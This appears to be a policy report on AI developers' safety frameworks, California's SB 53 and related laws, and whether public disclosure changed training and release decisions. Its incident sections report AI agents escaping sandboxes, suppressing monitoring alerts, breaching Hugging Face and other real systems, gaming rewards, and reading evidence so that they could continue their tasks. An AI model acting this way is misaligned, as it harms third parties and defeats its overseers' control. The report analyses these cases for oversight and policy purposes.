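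In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, did not contain those thresholds. This looks like a weakening of the commitment, although the earlier document was only a draft. xAI may have had a good technical reason for the change, but it published no explanation. A dated record of when it began to reconsider the thresholds, and what evidence it considered, would show whether the reason came before the test results.

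Readers also need to know what replaced the old commitment and whether it protects against the same danger. Google DeepMind fails this test because it dropped the example of a doubling in the speed of AI progress, so outsiders now have no figure with which to judge whether AI has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's version 3.0 is harder to judge. The company gave specific reasons for the change, and readers can check some of them, such as the RAND finding. But the reasons mostly concern what one company can achieve alone, and they are not evidence that an unguarded model would be less dangerous than Anthropic thought in 2023. Even if the reasons are correct, version 3.0 may give the public less protection.

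Readers can't question a change they haven't noticed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. California requires only a published justification for a material revision, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either with a general description. In Zhu's eight pairs, companies' longer accounts left out about as much as shorter ones. Companies that published more separate items tended to leave out less, although eight pairs are too few to be sure.

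A redline is useful, but it marks a weakened commitment the same way as a corrected comma. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, it wrote that it had made two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic did not clearly identify two of them in its written explanations, or state in anything it published whether those two strengthened or weakened a commitment.

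Companies would also have to keep old versions available and label new ones. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its separate compliance framework, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody could check the changelog against them.

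A complete list would make it more embarrassing for a company to weaken its promises, but would not prevent it from doing so. In the earlier example, the embarrassment might raise the cost of a revision from $20 million to $40 million. The company would then tolerate somewhat longer delays, but it would still rewrite the promise to avoid one costing $300 million. To bind itself more tightly, a company would have to give somebody else some control over revisions. Anthropic's trust could have had this role, but version 2.2 of the policy only required the company to consult it about changes.

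## What changes when the law requires disclosure?

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked its reputation but faced no specific penalty. In January 2026, California's SB 53 took effect and made it illegal for the largest developers to break their frameworks. These developers still write the frameworks themselves and can revise them.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

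All frontier developers have some duties under the law. Large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more.

| What the developer must produce | Which developers | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large only | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Transparency report: basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | All | The public | By the time of release |
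| Transparency report: summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large only | The public | By the time of release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large only | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |

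The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and outside evaluation. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluation by explaining that it uses outside evaluators only occasionally. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits.

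SB 53's deadline for transparency reports would have mattered in 2025, when Google published its Gemini card late and OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. The law defines frontier models by computing power, so a company can't avoid the reporting duty by calling a model "non-frontier". But the law exempts releases whose main purpose is to let others develop or evaluate the model, so a company might argue that an experimental version needs no report. Outsiders also can't easily check the computing figure, because many developers keep it secret.

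For Anthropic and OpenAI, the duty to report on released models changes fairly little, because a system card with the required information counts as a transparency report. The ban on false statements may matter more. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and also bars large ones from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

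Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of these companies and a far smaller share for the leading ones. The total penalty could be higher because the law does not define what counts as one violation.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. Most of its protections apply only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who saw colleagues cut a test short, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and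 share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Directors may therefore learn of a problem in time to delay a release, while the public usually has to wait for the system card.

### What only officials see

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
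- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to elicit such behaviour.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

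Many failures to contain a model would not have to be reported even to officials. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable on its own only if it kills or injures someone. The best known of these cases, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, caused no reported injuries. It would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute.

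The advantage of confidential reporting is that a company may tell an official things it would not tell its competitors. The local governments that used AI FactSheets had a similar experience with vendors. But customers, investors and journalists cannot respond to a report they never see, so any pressure on the company has to come from the officials who read it.

This matters most for models that only staff use. A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others. Before then, the public can read how the company says it manages internal use, but not what it found when it assessed a particular model.

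AI developers could use mine-safety reports as a guide to what to publish about these models. Mine owners disclose serious violations as well as deaths, and an AI developer could disclose how often its models left a test environment or got around monitoring, and how much testing it had done. It could also say when staff began using a model widely and whether outside evaluators had finished testing it by then. Publishing this information wouldn't help an attacker much. The developer could give details of the models' weaknesses, and of the systems the models could reach, to officials or auditors instead.

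The number of escapes a company reports could mislead readers who don't know how well it detects them. Suppose one company's models escape 100 times and it notices 80, while another's escape 200 times and it notices 40. The second company would report half as many escapes and look safer, although its models escaped twice as often. An independent reviewer would therefore have to examine the monitoring too.

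### New York, Illinois and Europe

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline would let officials warn other possible victims much sooner, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

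Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could determine whether a company had followed its framework, which readers of a system card usually cannot do. The audit would not make a weak framework stricter, and, as Power feared, a company might learn to keep excellent records without becoming safer.

The EU relies more on confidential reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) explains that the AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training data but directs further disclosures, including on risk mitigation, to governments and to companies that build on the model. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk, but need not publish more than a summary.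 A regulator with the full report can ask better questions than the public can, if it has staff who understand the answers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do.

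The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the model's system card, the company had said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability.

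OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

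The dispute raises two legal questions under SB 53. The first is whether OpenAI followed its framework. The law has no good-faith exception for breaking a framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework's text required. The second is whether OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance. The ambiguity would help the company more on this question, because the law excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith.

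A court might also ask whether the sentence in the system card explained the old rule or changed it. If the sentence made a material change, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require a company to announce such a change before releasing a model, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has relied on it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office's later subpoena and lawsuit concern cybersecurity incidents, and what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex remains unsettled. Still, the law had some effect, because OpenAI had to argue that it had complied. Before 2026, it could have answered a watchdog by saying that its framework was voluntary.

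### A company's own words in court

A company can also get into legal trouble over voluntary safety statements. CNA explained in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive practices if, for example, its claims about safeguards prove inaccurate. No general federal law then required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they found in testing. A public company must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and this rule would apply to Anthropic once its shares were listed.

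California used its own deception law against OpenAI. After subpoenaing the company, Attorney General Rob Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers that fail to prevent cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". He sued on November 16, 2026. One of the state's two claims is that OpenAI misled the public, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law. In the complaint, the department contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with its failure to notice that agents had escaped in the weeks before the breach, and alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

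The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. This claim concerns what the company did, so the state could pursue it even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is far below SB 53's maximum, but the other remedies could be much more expensive. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

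No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has a point about its transparency, since some of the evidence against it comes from its own publications. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

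Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude from this that they should publish less, but Bonta also criticises OpenAI for what it withheld. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a court accepts this, withholding information could do a company as much legal harm as publishing it.

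The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop the company from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. If he succeeds, a court will have imposed the outside check that California's legislature left out of SB 53.

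A safety practice can also become binding through an agreement with the state. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a report by Politico, describes an agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025 to get approval for its corporate restructuring. Its security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI probably can't change such an agreement on its own, although it can change its framework that way.

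### Kept promises or vaguer ones

Legal liability gives a company reason both to keep its promises and to promise less. Which it does depends largely on how burdensome the promises would be to keep.

Suppose promising two weeks of outside testing before every release would win a developer $12 million a year in extra business. Twice a year, the testers won't finish in time unless the developer delays the model. Each delay would cost $3 million, while breaking the promise, without legal liability, would cost only $1 million in bad press. The developer therefore makes the promise and then breaks it.

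Suppose liability raises the cost of each breach to $10 million. If each delay costs $3 million, liability changes the company's conduct: it will accept two delays, because the promise still leaves it $6 million better off. But if each delay costs $15 million, the company would rather pay $10 million for each breach, and the promise would lose it $8 million a year. It will instead promise "appropriate" testing. The public then gets no more testing than before and can no longer point to a broken promise.

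SB 53 does little to prevent this. It bans misleading statements but not vague ones, and it lets companies set their own thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Zhu found that revisions of existing frameworks have mostly weakened them, but the weakening began before the law took effect, so the law cannot be the only cause. It is also too early to compare frameworks from before and after 2026 and separate the effect of liability from that of competition.

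Legislators could give companies less reason to write vague frameworks by specifying what a framework must contain, such as a numerical threshold or a minimum period of outside testing. Courts could do the same by holding companies liable for careless conduct whatever their documents say, as California is asking in its nuisance claim. CNA describes a similar US Senate proposal that would let officials ask AI companies for evidence that they were taking precautions against harm. Vague wording would give a company under such a duty little legal protection, and a precise record of its tests might help its defence.

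### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024. They recommended that the state "trust but verify": it should rely on developers' expertise, since developers know most about their own models, while making sure that others can check what they say. They called transparency a means to accountability that is often insufficient without verification. The legislature cited their work in SB 53.

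They also point out that developers can disclose only what they know, and that no developer fully understands the risks of its own technology. Outside evaluators can help because they are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds, and can be independent of the company. Disclosures that are both public and verified should make it harder for a developer to hide that its safety practices have fallen behind its rivals'.

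Ziosi and her co-authors argued in November 2026 that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, which makes it more defensible as a first step than as a permanent arrangement. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

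The law has so far done more for trust than for verification. It requires neither audits nor access for outside evaluators, and the state receives much of its information in summaries that the companies write. The Attorney General can investigate, but according to his office's complaint, it got little from OpenAI even with subpoenas. People with the necessary expertise are also scarce, and companies compete for them. Since working on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves suggest how small the field is, though they don't show that the report favours the industry.

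Critics could call SB 53 transparency washing, which means publishing information to appear accountable while avoiding rules that would restrict a company's conduct. The criticism has some force, because the law lets companies write their own standards and omits the audits that were in an earlier draft. It would be stronger if SB 53 had replaced stricter rules, but California had none because Newsom had vetoed them. SB 53 also gives the state grounds to sue a developer that breaks its own framework, so the law is not purely cosmetic. The criticism will become more convincing if the Attorney General never uses that power, or if officials collect incident reports without acting on them.

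### Trade secrets and free speech

Developers can also challenge disclosure laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's training-data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets were valuable because they were not public.

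The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact their secrets and mainly requires them to disclose risks and safeguards. But redaction can make it harder for outsiders to repeat a company's tests, because the test tasks and safeguard settings they would need are also the details the company can most easily describe as secret or dangerous.

A free-speech challenge might do more damage. American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell, following *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. They are less tolerant of laws that make companies express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

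SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date, and judgements about the likelihood of catastrophe, which are closer to opinion even though they concern the company's own product. Lawmakers who fear a legal challenge therefore have a reason to ask for test results and descriptions of safeguards instead of general assessments. This would also help readers, since test results are easier to compare.

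### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These rules would govern conduct at the stage that public transparency reports leave out.

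OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the proposal might also create a "moat" against competitors, because large companies can afford monitoring more easily than new ones. He added that the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument about costs when it opposed state rules in 2025, warning California Governor Gavin Newsom that early-stage teams often could not bear them.

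The moat argument depends on whom the rules would cover. SB 53's framework requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so extending them would not burden a typical start-up unless legislators also lowered the threshold. The more immediate effect would be to stop OpenAI's large rivals from gaining an advantage by going without the expensive monitoring that OpenAI had already adopted after the breach. The proposal could therefore both serve OpenAI's interests and improve safety by making every large developer pay for monitoring.

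OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation with regulators and investors, and voicing support for regulation is easier than accepting it. How the company responds once legislators draft a bill will be better evidence of its motives, particularly if the bill includes outside inspection or large penalties.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document is a "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) adds that the accord covers an external auditor and a board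 committee.

On paper, the accord promises audits, which the final version of California's SB 53 does not require. But nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the accord. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish a framework, report incidents to the state or protect employees who complain, all of which SB 53 requires of large developers.

The accord might still have some legal effect through deception law. If a company told its customers that it had robust controls and an outside auditor but had neither, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could argue that it had misled them. The claim about the auditor would be much easier to disprove, because "robust" has no agreed meaning.

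Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national one, the effect on developers would depend on whether it kept an enforceable duty. If the national law contained only the accord's principles, developers could break their safety frameworks without risking SB 53's penalties.

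## Have disclosures changed decisions to train, secure or release models?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped evaluations, paused training and held back models, and they published dated accounts of much of this. If disclosure governs conduct, it should affect decisions like these. Checking this means establishing, for each decision, what the company already knew, what anyone had published by then, who had reacted, and what else could explain the decision. Dates alone cannot settle the question, partly because a company may act differently when it expects to publish.

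### From Hugging Face's post to OpenAI's pause

On July 16, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI had already missed several chances to find out what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training and testing had been leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which models have to exploit software flaws. The on-call staff advised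 that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents accessed the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems produced the alert that finally led it to act. At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and published its first account on July 21. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models involved, and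 on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main one.

Hugging Face's post contributed little to the first shutdown. It probably helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same event, but the alert did not depend on it, and OpenAI's staff would have had reason to call Hugging Face about stolen credentials anyway.

The longer pause is harder to explain. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI says it did this because of the breach and the early evidence about Astra's abilities, and that the work caused "great cost and delays" to research. It does not list publicity as a reason, though a company would be unlikely to do so.

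Agents had also taken control of Artifactory in early July, but OpenAI told only the software's maker about the flaw, and evaluations resumed within two days. After the later breach became public, some training stopped for weeks. Publicity may have made OpenAI more cautious, but severity alone could also explain the difference. The second event was much more serious because the agents had attacked another company's production systems, and the leaders who handled the first had not understood what the message board meant.

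Outside reviewers published their findings on August 26, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause, so publication could not have prompted it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, wrote a 91-page review. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period excludes the June 27 advice to let the run continue and everything managers decided after learning of the breach, so the review was better suited to explaining the agents' behaviour than the company's.

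OpenAI's account became more candid over those five weeks. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the May and June sightings. The August report included them, which led to headlines such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The presence of outside reviewers may have encouraged this change in reporting, or OpenAI may have learned more as it investigated.

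The new safeguards are a change in conduct. Before the breach, OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that went wrong. After the breach, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

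The old arrangement had given the weakest protection to the main model in the breach, an internal prototype that the public was never going to use. In later tests, the settings that OpenAI uses in its products reduced models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This pattern would fit a company that protected only the models it had to report on, but it could also have other explanations. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and paying customers would want protection whether or not OpenAI published a system card.

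### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure had its clearest effect on a competitor, Anthropic. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it began reviewing its own test records on July 23 in response to what OpenAI had published two days earlier. It found signs of unintended internet access and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

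The review covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left them connected. In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the three organisations on July 27, and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30.

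The halt came a week before Anthropic's own publication, which therefore could not have caused it. OpenAI's publication very probably caused it. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and no other trigger is apparent. Anthropic had little reason to invent this explanation, since crediting a rival meant admitting that its own monitoring had missed the problem for months. A private warning from OpenAI might have worked equally well, but publication reached every developer at once.

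OpenAI's account also influenced what Anthropic fixed. Anthropic's models had used a connection left open by mistake, so its own incidents mainly showed that it needed to check that test environments were closed. OpenAI's models had escaped a closed environment through an unknown flaw. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic writes that this made clear it should strengthen the sandbox itself. It moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and had its models look for ways to escape.

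Anthropic took several other steps in August. It built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the model can carry it out, and it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices, such as confirming that each task has a solution. It is harder to tell what prompted these steps. By then Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents, and on August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Either disclosure could have prompted the steps, but Anthropic might also have taken them in response to the incidents even if nothing had been published.

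The same August post describes some changes that began before the summer's disclosures and so cannot have resulted from them. In early April, Anthropic began an effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Also in April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In each case, staff saw a problem and managers acted months before telling the public.

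Preparing for an outside review also seems to have helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a set that its July search had missed. As Anthropic later reported in a longer assessment, these records contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

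Anthropic also corrected its July explanation, which had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed that everything was simulated. Researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. The company has since added a pre-release test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Publishing quickly made the first account less accurate, but it also let outsiders question that account while the investigation continued.

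One of those outsiders was Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, who had written to Anthropic on August 10. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the company's reply "insufficient". He used details from OpenAI's technical report to ask more specific questions, including whether anyone had noticed strange activity before July 23 and whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished. He also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic eventually said in its assessment that they were not.

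His letter does not appear to have delayed the release of Opus 5.5. On August 31 Anthropic was still planning the METR review, which it later agreed would last at least eight weeks. It released the model on September 22, well before a review of that length could have finished.

### Astra and its successor

Astra's release shows in more detail how a published framework affects a decision. OpenAI's framework defines the "critical" level for cybersecurity partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

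OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that in further tests Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so.

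Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, and that when this happened, tasks running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. OpenAI's choice of measures that inconvenienced its customers suggests that it wasn't only trying to look careful.

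Managers learned from the test results what Astra could do, and the framework required stronger safeguards for a critical model both during development and before release. A private rule with the same threshold could have led to the same decision. Because the rule was public, outsiders would recognise a breach, and the company would risk penalties under SB 53. Announcing the suspected rating in August made a release without those safeguards riskier still, because critics would have known to look for them. But OpenAI had probably already decided to comply, since a company that planned to ignore its framework would hardly have announced the problem within a day. In that case, the announcement only made the decision harder to reverse.

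OpenAI also used what it had learned from Hugging Face to design a test. It placed tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks and recorded whether a model attacked those targets instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests without production safeguards, whereas Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", saying that it respects restrictions and tends to stay within its authorised scope.

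That claim may have mattered for the next model. On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before any reader could react to a system card. Managers may have foreseen that the card would have to report worse results on the quality they had just praised in Astra. They may equally have feared another breach, which after that summer would have been reason enough to shelve the release. The decision shows that internal testing can stop a release, but without a record of the managers' discussion, it is unclear whether the prospect of publishing the results influenced them.

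### Openness that changed little

OpenAI's handling of an Australian incident suggests that its openness after July had not become a habit. In August it learned that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but it did not tell the Australian government until September 10. In the meantime it published *Path to Astra*, in which it promised to share what it learned and be clear about what remained uncertain.

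OpenAI acted faster in the Hugging Face case, contacting the company on the day it found the stolen credentials and going public the day after. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was tracing its source, so OpenAI could not have kept its part secret for long. OpenAI may move faster when the victim has already gone public, or the Australian access may have seemed less urgent. Anthropic was prompt without such pressure. Within three days of identifying the incidents, it began notifying organisations that had noticed nothing.

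According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August *Risk Report*, about four months after it ended, so public reaction to the report cannot have prompted the fix. Even then, the gap received little attention, and most coverage led with the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk. Staff may have fixed the gap partly because they knew they would have to describe it, but there is no direct evidence of this.

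System cards also contain warnings that did not stop a release. Anthropic reported in earlier cards that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, although the model had called the practice unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway, which may have been reasonable, because price-fixing in a simulation harms nobody, and the company may have changed the model's training in response. It now regards what it reported about both models as milder forms of the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents.

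Anthropic's handling of its testing environments is harder to defend. After publishing evidence that its models could be reckless in pursuit of a task, it continued to run cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off and relied largely on one layer of defence for containment. The people running the tests could read that evidence in the model cards. Anthropic strengthened the containment only after another company's models had escaped.

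### Sorting the cases

The table rates how likely it is that disclosure changed each decision. "Likely" means that a dated account links the decision to a disclosure or an outside review and that other explanations are weaker. "Possible" means that the timing fits but another explanation is about as good.

| Decision | Main alternative explanation | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reviews its test records and halts cybersecurity evaluations, July 23 | A private warning could have had the same effect | Likely |
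| Anthropic strengthens its sandboxes against unknown flaws | General concern about more capable models | Likely |
| Anthropic finds a fourth incident and widens its search | Pressure from Congress | Likely, through outside review |
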